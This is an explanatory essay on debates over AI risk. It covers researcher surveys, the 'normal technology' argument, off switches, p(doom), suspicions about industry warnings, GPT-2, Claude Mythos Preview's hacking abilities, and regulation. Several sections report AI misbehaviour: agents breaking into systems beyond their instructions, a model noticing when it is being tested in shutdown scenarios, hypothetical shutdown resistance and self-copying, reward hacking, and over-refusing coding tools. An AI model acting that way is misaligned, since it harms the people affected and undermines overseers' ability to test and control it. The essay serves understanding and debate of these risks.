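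Some respondents understood the argument they read but thought it was a bad one, and they had specific objections. One complained that the writer had extrapolated from a few data points, and argued that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length physics allows. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

### What machine-learning researchers like to read

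Longer conversations may have more effect. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented the main arguments about advanced AI to them. Of these researchers, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Field's texts seem to have had much less effect, but Gates's researchers were judging for themselves whether their beliefs had changed, and no comparison group was interviewed about something else. For some, the lasting effect could also have been a stronger belief that the arguments are wrong.

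Gates then tested written and recorded material in a separate pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 randomly selected conference authors rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was "More Is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. A talk by Gates on the interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by Russell's piece and one by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Two of the most direct arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, came last, although both were popular among effective altruists.

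The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and they asked for empirical evidence. Steinhardt's essay addresses this difference in taste by contrasting two approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take the philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that sound implausible today. A reader trained in the engineering approach can follow every step of a philosophical argument and still feel that she has seen no evidence.

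These ratings show which pieces researchers liked more than which ones persuaded them, since the pilot didn't test whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed. One reader of the results pointed out that the best-liked pieces also made milder claims about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred them because there was less in them to disagree with. The raters also knew who had written each piece, and Gates had written one of them. Another reader, after skimming the written comments, thought that many of the researchers already knew the basic arguments and did not accept them. He objected to the assumption that the arguments were right and only needed better presentation.

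### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative to the warnings comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because a new capability has no effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, since owners first had to redesign them. (Military AI is outside their argument.)

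Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could cause a catastrophe only if a capable system gained power over important things and people then lost control of it. Many safety specialists doubt that anyone can prevent AI from gaining that power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent it from gaining that power with methods engineers already know. They would give an AI system access only to the files and tools it needs, use automatic cut-offs to halt it if it crossed a safety limit, and have people monitor what it did.

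They also think that ordinary business practice would filter out dangerous systems. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of something important.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that the boldest users of AI determine how quickly it is adopted, even if hospitals and courts are cautious. For example, after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, its owner withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions. Alexander expects the most important early users to be the AI companies themselves, which face little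 regulation and can use each model to help build the next. If that process accelerates, a system could become extremely capable before the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has begun.

The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI today. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures could be right, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than checking a diagnosis, but each side has chosen the figure that supports its argument.

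Other critics question the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that the word is wrong if AI can eventually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

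### How far away is the danger?

Sceptics can argue that it is too early to prepare for machines that nobody knows how to build. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about factories but had no hope of predicting computers. Early precautions can also do harm. If governments let only a few firms build powerful AI in order to prevent misuse, those firms gain power, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relies on it.

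The case for acting now depends on how much warning people will get. Alexander expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of his 2025 essay. He doesn't assume a sudden jump, since even smooth exponential growth can outrun the people trying to respond. If safeguards take a decade to develop and the danger might arrive in five years, waiting for certainty means starting too late. On this view, even a modest chance of early arrival justifies some work today.

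Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI self-improvement would change their conclusion, because better software can't remove outside obstacles such as regulation and the time people need to change how they work. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere near self-improving AI. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Evidence about how far AI companies have automated their own research should therefore matter to both sides.

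### Goals and off switches

People who say "AI is just a tool" may mean that AI has no desires. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Defenders of the warnings can accept this, because instrumental convergence requires only a system that chooses actions by their results. A chess program has no wish to win, but it protects its queen because losing the queen makes winning less likely. Companies are building agents to choose actions in this way.

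Sceptics can reasonably answer that a chess program protects its queen but never stops its owner from closing the window, because its owner isn't part of the game. To resist being switched off, a system must be able to take its operators and its own off switch into account, and pursue its task with few other constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a system to maximise a single score over a long period is known to cause trouble, and mention a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. They think a system trained this way would be more useless than dangerous in the real world. Their answer is stronger for narrow programs than for agents that operate computers, because such an agent may be able to alter the controls on it.

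The practical case for the off switch is that people own the machines and control the electricity. Engineers routinely build equipment that stops when something goes wrong, and an AI system needs a lot of hardware to run. Respondents who agree that "we can always turn off our AIs" probably have these facts in mind.

Believers object to the word "always" because an off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to use it. A system might copy itself elsewhere, or behave well until it had become hard to replace. Even without deception, the managers of a hospital that runs on AI might hesitate to turn it off if they only suspected a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on more than the switch. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and argue that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the system and use other AI tools to catch deception.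 They also say that controlling AI without solving alignment doesn't seem particularly hard, one of the claims Alexander disputes.

### Can a risk without a track record have a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any percentage given for AI catastrophe is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases or precise model to base it on. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. The spread of estimates supports their argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses from 0%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50%, by Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long warned of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes existential risk seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard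 method for calculating these numbers.

People who defend numerical estimates reply that decisions have to be made whether or not anyone can calculate the odds. A government that does nothing about a possible catastrophe is acting as though the chance is small or nothing useful can be done. Stating a number at least lets other people see that assumption and challenge it. Putting the risk at 10% also commits a person to caring a good deal about the outcome, which saying "it can't be ruled out" hardly does.

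Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more observations would show which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where further study can't remove most of the uncertainty.

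Astronomers responded to that 2% by watching the asteroid closely, so it is an awkward example for anyone who wants to dismiss speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research and monitoring. They object to drastic restrictions based on numbers nobody can justify, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears in arguments about "P(doom)". The comparison is also weak because observing an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas people may have to build and use more capable AI systems to find out whether those systems are dangerous.

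### Which objections does the behaviour of agents in 2026 affect?

The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 most weaken the objection that AI is only a tool and so can't act against its operators' intentions. Whether or not those agents had goals in any deeper sense, they did harm that their operators hadn't asked for. The break-ins also make it harder to dismiss AI risk as too remote to worry about. They have less bearing on when AGI will arrive, because Field defined AGI for his respondents as AI that is better than the best human scientists, and an agent doesn't need to be that capable to break into a computer.

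The evidence about the off switch supports both sides. Nobody permanently lost control of an AI system, so a sceptic can say that the switch still works. But the agents did damage before anyone stopped them, and a more capable system might do more in the same time.

The break-ins also provide mixed support for the normal-technology argument. They are a strong argument for limits on access and close monitoring, the kind of precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But they cast some doubt on the more optimistic claim that companies will adopt adequate precautions as a matter of course, because the agents came from leading AI companies.

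According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Anthropic reported before the summer that its Mythos Preview model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This happened most in scenarios about topics such as resisting shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch badly behaved systems in low-stakes trials, but such trials reveal less if a system can recognise them and behave differently. However, Anthropic could detect and count these cases, which supports the claim that defenders can look inside a system for signs of deception.

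None of this provides the missing track record for extinction. Investigators can now begin to count how often AI agents exceed their instructions, and insurers may one day price that risk. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would also need to know how often a small failure grows into an unstoppable one, and they can't learn that from failures that people stopped, however many they count.

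## Why do many developers suspect the motives behind safety warnings?

Many developers doubt warnings about AI because the companies that issue them also sell it. They say a warning works as an advertisement, because a model that is too dangerous to release must be very powerful. They also say frightened lawmakers will write rules that large companies can afford to follow, but small competitors and people who give their models away cannot. The companies do have both incentives. But British government tests have confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of the most disputed warning of 2026, could complete simulated attacks that no earlier model had finished. Several of the largest AI companies also opposed the best-known law that was supposed to protect them from smaller competitors.

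The large developer surveys don't include questions about AI companies' motives, so it is unclear how many developers share these suspicions. The nearest figure comes from Field, who found that 43% of experts considered catastrophic risks "generally overstated" but didn't ask who was overstating them or why. In the University College London survey, researchers in industry were more likely than those in universities to say the public worries too much about AI, which fits poorly with the first charge. However, few industry researchers would have written their employers' announcements.

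### Danger as a selling point

AI companies depend on investors who pay for what future models might do. A company that warns that its new model could upset the world's computer security is also telling investors that the model is very valuable. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that the Bloomberg writer Matt Levine calls this "business negging", after the trick of attracting someone with a put-down. Levine joked that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reached a $150 billion valuation by saying that nobody should allow OpenAI to build its product.

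Programmers who argue about this online often ask why a company would call its own product dangerous if it weren't. One answer is that investors value these companies at far more than their present profits justify, so a warning that makes the product sound powerful can add more to a company's valuation than it loses in sales. Others reply that most people at the leading labs sincerely believe the warnings. Both could be right, since an employee can believe a warning that also raises the value of her shares, and companies may hire the people who most believe in their mission. Some developers are also irritated when a coding tool refuses a harmless request on safety grounds.

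### GPT-2, the first disputed warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. The decision was unusual because AI researchers usually shared their models at the time.

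OpenAI made only modest claims in its announcement. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also admitted that it had picked the published samples by hand, and that even on familiar topics only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. But Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration. OpenAI also ended the announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs, and within six months it had set up a profit-making arm and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The publicity may well have helped, but that doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the model to get it.

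Most academic reaction to GPT-2 was negative, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Critics said that the model was just a larger version of an earlier one and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it secret except to generate hype. IEEE Spectrum reports that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but took no side on whether it should have published the model.

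Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, thought the critics were overlooking the importance of showing that something is possible, which can matter more than a technical advance. Lay people he spoke to were amazed by GPT-2, and his own earlier warnings about this kind of misuse had drawn little attention.

He also worked out how much protection the secrecy gave. Training the model in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each:

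10 × $7.34 × 24 × 30 ≈ $53,000

Trial and error might double the cost. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but a small group trying to build defences might not be able to. Withholding the model would therefore give people a couple of months to prepare, but leave it to those with money. Howard couldn't decide whether OpenAI had done the right thing. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers had to consider how people might misuse their work.

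OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November 2019, and let outside researchers study the full model before the public could use it. Cornell University researchers found that 72% of people in one group considered articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had selected the best GPT-2 samples. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI published the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

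The lack of misuse before November counts against the warning, though less than it may seem, because it was partly a result of few people having the full model. But no wave of GPT-2 propaganda is known to have followed the full release either. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive calls the concern "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. When an earlier OpenAI post played down the company's 2019 caution, Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that releasing the model in steps had been sensible given what people knew, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it.

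Jack Clark, another author of the GPT-2 announcement, takes a position between the two. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark says that well-founded predictions about AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. OpenAI was roughly right about what people would do with language models, but wrong to expect it from GPT-2. AI-assisted fraud did appear later, with much stronger models.

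### Claude Mythos Preview

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2019 announcement that OpenAI would withhold the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. They later helped found Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. Developers who remembered that OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 within a year of its warning had good reason to be wary.

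This time Anthropic warned about hacking. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. It also said that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos could turn a flaw into a working attack and combine several flaws into a complete break-in.

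Anthropic limited the model to participants in Project Glasswing, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 more organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still restricted Mythos 5.1, a later version, to a small set of vetted organisations.

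The usual reply to the advertising charge is that withholding Mythos from general release cost Anthropic a lot of money. Its annualised revenue had reportedly grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the previous three months, so a better model would probably have sold well. But Anthropic still offered Mythos to participants, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they put in and $125 per million that the model wrote. If the $100 million in credits was valued at those prices, it also cost Anthropic less than $100 million to provide. Sceptics add that the model may not have been ready for general release, in which case Anthropic gave up little. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue it lost.

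### The technical objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that Anthropic had left out two things that security engineers need to know. The first was the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that aren't real. Without it, engineers can't judge how useful a tool is, however impressive "thousands of vulnerabilities" sounds. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 flaws and an engineer needs an hour to check each one. If 900 are real, she spends just over an hour per real flaw. If only 50 are real, she spends 20 hours per real flaw, and the tool may not be worth using.

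The second omission was a comparison with existing tools. Engineers already use fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, and static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. If these tools could have found most of the same flaws for less money, Mythos would add little. Ingram replies that speed still matters, because many flaws survive only because finding them isn't worth an expert's time. A machine that works much faster can make the search worthwhile, including for attackers.

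The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, felt that "we were played". He argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model under easier conditions than attackers face, that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. He did accept Mythos as a proof of concept and a reason to improve regulation and security.

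Anthropic's own results support his first point. In one experiment, Mythos produced a full exploit in 72% of attempts against a simulated Firefox browser that lacked some of its usual defences. Nearly all of these exploits relied on two flaws that had already been fixed in the real browser. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate fell to 4.4%. Quoting only the 72% figure therefore greatly exaggerates the danger to an up-to-date browser. However, Anthropic published the lower figure too, although an advertiser would have had reason to leave it out.

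The second point is weaker. Its main support is a test by the security company Aisle, in which all eight openly available models it tried detected a flaw that Anthropic had highlighted in the operating system FreeBSD. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes this test and also cites the head of Hugging Face, who said that small models had recovered much of Anthropic's analysis. A reader pointed out that these were two accounts of the same experiment. More importantly, Aisle had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints about what to look for, while Mythos had to find flaws in entire programs, which is much harder.

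Aisle acknowledged this limit but argued that a well-designed system could do the searching and then pass small pieces of code to a cheap model. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. It also didn't test the ability to build complete attacks, which worried Anthropic's researchers most.

Newport also argues that using AI to find software flaws was not new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, and Anthropic had said that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 zero-days. On a standard security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%. Newport calls this solid incremental progress, but the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, so the benchmark alone can't show whether the step was small. Newport concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone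 independent has checked them.

### What the British tests answered

The UK government's AI Security Institute independently checked a good part of these claims by running its own tests on Mythos, and it published the results within about a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One kind uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. Mythos succeeded on them 73% of the time.

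The harder test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

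Three completions against none would be weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and completed three in total, all three would come from the same model about one time in five. The average number of steps is more convincing because it uses all the attempts, including the failures.

In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. In February the institute had estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models did substantially better than that trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

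| Objection | What the institute's tests show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic made up the ability or tuned the model to well-known benchmarks | Largely answered, since Mythos also did well on tests that the institute built |
| Mythos is only slightly better than earlier models | Partly answered: 22 steps against 16, and results above the previous trend |
| Small, openly available models can do much the same | Not tested; all nine models compared on The Last Ones came from Anthropic or OpenAI |
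| Nobody knows the false-positive rate | Not measured |
| Existing security tools might do as well | Not compared |
| The test conditions were too easy | Still a problem: the networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access |

The last row matters for judging the danger, because the institute did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms in a real company, and says it can't be sure that Mythos could attack a well-defended system. It concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. Newport quotes the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who claimed that such a tool would let any criminal hack any major infrastructure system. The ability the institute describes is far more limited, but it is still serious because many real networks are weakly defended.

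Developers drew different conclusions from the same tests. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought they supported Anthropic's claims. He also cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more money the testers spent running it. If so, defenders will have to spend more on finding their own flaws than attackers spend looking for them, which means more revenue for the company selling the model.

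According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had little reason to fix imaginary flaws, so most of the 271 were presumably real. But these figures don't settle Khlaaf's criticism, because they don't show how many false reports Mozilla's engineers rejected or how many of the flaws a fuzzer would have caught.

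GPT-5.5's result supports both sides of the argument about withholding Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute placed the two models at a similar level. If a competitor could catch up within weeks, Mythos was less exceptional than the coverage suggested, and withholding it could only briefly delay public access to similar abilities. But Anthropic had predicted that these abilities would soon spread, and a few weeks are useful to a software maker with hundreds of flaws to fix.

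### "Doom trolling"

Newport's other complaint is about AI companies' conduct. In *Dear AI Companies*, he uses the term "doom trolling" for their habit of publicising the terrible things their own products might do. His target is *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that improves itself, not the Mythos announcement. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less careful carmakers exist.

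Newport argues that AI companies should stop at once, and try to stop everyone else, if they believe their products could destroy the economy or the human race, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Many programmers put the first point more bluntly, saying that people who thought they were building something that might kill everyone would surely quit.

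The companies usually argue that others will build the technology anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. Newport rejects this as a pose. The argument is convenient, since it lets a company do what it already wanted to do, but it doesn't contradict itself. A person can think that an arms race is dangerous, that staying out of it would change nothing, and that an agreement to slow down would be best.

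Newport would prefer AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explaining the benefits of their products and affirming that they don't intend to cause existential damage. One of his readers pointed to the oil companies of the 1970s, which knew that their products posed grave risks and hid it. If AI companies know of a danger, staying silent would spare people some anxiety but leave them less informed. Even if Newport is right that the companies are hypocrites, their warnings could still be true.

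### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that are supposed to protect the public end up protecting the industry. Many developers have a direct interest in this because they use open models, whose makers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A law that made publishing weights too risky would take away tools these developers depend on and leave them buying from the companies that had called for the law.

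Critics had an early example in May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Licensing is a well-known way to keep out competitors, although Altman also said the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects.

The first big test was SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

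The strongest objection concerned open models. Once a company has published a model's weights, strangers can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A company that might be liable for what those strangers did would have a reason to stop publishing. Wiener's amendments reduced this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the company's control and passing responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. But start-ups that relied on free models from Meta still worried that Meta would stop providing them.

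The companies' positions don't fit the capture theory well. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could most easily have afforded to comply, all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. That is roughly the opposite of the objection that the bill would crush small companies.

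The argument became personal in October 2025, after Clark published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He wrote that AI companies were "growing" powerful systems they did not fully understand, and compared them to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and announces that it is a hammer. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Ingram reports, and said it was to blame for a "frenzy" of state laws that was harming start-ups.

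Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also pointed to California's SB 53, which Anthropic had just supported and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires companies that train the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks's motives can be questioned too, because venture capitalists profit when start-ups face fewer rules.

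Other companies have taken varied positions on the new state laws. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of separate state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, while calling for a national standard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded a rival group that opposes strict state rules. This spending on opposing sides makes a joint industry plan to shut out newcomers seem less likely.

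The charge doesn't depend on companies having a joint plan, though. One company could gain from rules that suit its way of working, and Anthropic already does much of what SB 53 requires. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on smaller firms. A $5 million compliance cost is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers could also later lower a threshold that spares start-ups today. Clark himself has warned that "policy is a ratchet", because governments seldom give back power, and he urged people to be extremely cautious about granting it.

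There is also direct evidence that AI companies think about shutting out rivals. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But Altman was proposing to weaken his rivals by giving a model away, so the email shows the motive but doesn't support the theory that companies use safety warnings to act on it. It also suggests that opposing regulation and favouring open models can be just as self-interested as supporting regulation and favouring closed ones.

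The clearest case of a government acting on fears about a particular model hurt the company that made it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Officials may have acted because of what the models could do rather than what Anthropic had said about them. Either way, the models' reputation for being dangerous did not protect Anthropic from government restrictions, and its competitors could keep selling.

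### When a warning is informative

A listener should ask how likely the company would have been to give the same warning if the product were harmless. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if dangerous) / P(warning if harmless)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time whether or not the model was dangerous, she should still think 20% after seeing one. If it would issue a warning 90% of the time for a dangerous model but only 10% of the time for a harmless one, a warning should raise her odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

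If a company warns of danger as advertising, whether or not its product is dangerous, its warnings carry no information and developers can ignore them. But a developer who put the chance of danger at 20% before the warning should then leave it at 20%. To conclude from the company's motive that the danger isn't real, she would have to believe that it warns more often about harmless products than about dangerous ones.

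A company is less likely to give a false warning if doing so would hurt it more than giving a true one. Holding back a dangerous model loses sales but avoids lawsuits and blame for attacks, whereas holding back a harmless one loses the same sales and brings only publicity. Holding back a model is therefore evidence that the warning is true if the lost sales are worth more than the publicity. False warnings are also less likely when outsiders can check the claim, because a company that expects to be caught has less to gain from exaggerating.

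OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2, so the decision was weak evidence that its warning was sincere. It had no product to sell in early 2019 and lost no revenue, although it did annoy researchers whose goodwill it needed. Its claim about what the model could do was checkable and held up. Outside groups reproduced the model, and the Cornell study found its writing nearly as credible as real journalism. Nobody could check the forecast of harm in advance, and it turned out to be premature at best.

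Mythos is a stronger signal on both counts, with reservations. Anthropic gave up general sales, but it still had paying partners and got enormous publicity. The export order came two months after the April warning, so it can show that the warning was sincere only if Anthropic expected something like it. Later warnings deserve slightly more credit for sincerity, because every AI company now knows that a government may take its models offline. Outsiders have checked Mythos's ability more thoroughly than they could check GPT-2's, and the institute has confirmed much of it, at least against undefended networks.

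The remaining uncertainty about Mythos, as with GPT-2, is how soon such models will reach criminals and how much damage they will do to defended systems. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence on these questions from someone else. A developer who maintains widely used software can collect some of it herself. When she receives a flaw report from Mythos, she can run the exploit to see whether it works.

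## How much does media framing change what people believe?

Reading a few pages about catastrophic risks makes people somewhat more negative about AI for at least a few minutes. Wording changes, such as saying a chatbot "thinks" instead of "processes", make little measurable difference. Headlines about extinction make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they don't consistently reduce concern about nearer harms. These findings come from single sessions, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage.

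### Two ways coverage can work

News coverage can change which subjects people think about, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. After a week of stories about data centres, more people will think of electricity bills when a pollster mentions AI, even if no story has changed anyone's opinion. Framing affects how people judge a subject. Readers may judge the same event differently if one newspaper reports that AI has put 200 people out of work and another reports that it has made their employer more efficient.

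Agenda-setting should mainly affect unprompted concern, while framing could affect both prompted and unprompted concern.

Sociologists also use "frame" more broadly, to mean a whole way of understanding a subject. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identified three recurring debates: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Critics of phrases such as "the model decided" take a side in the debate about minds. They fear that such language misleads the public about what AI can do.

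### Does it matter whether a chatbot "thinks"?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that fear in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Anthropomorphic language describes a non-human thing in human terms. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no computer science background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants completed a survey about AI, read three articles totalling seven or eight pages, and then completed a second survey.

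The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five packets. Two were about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, they edited the same published articles into two versions, one describing it in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms. People given the human-like LLM packet read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the neutral one read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models.

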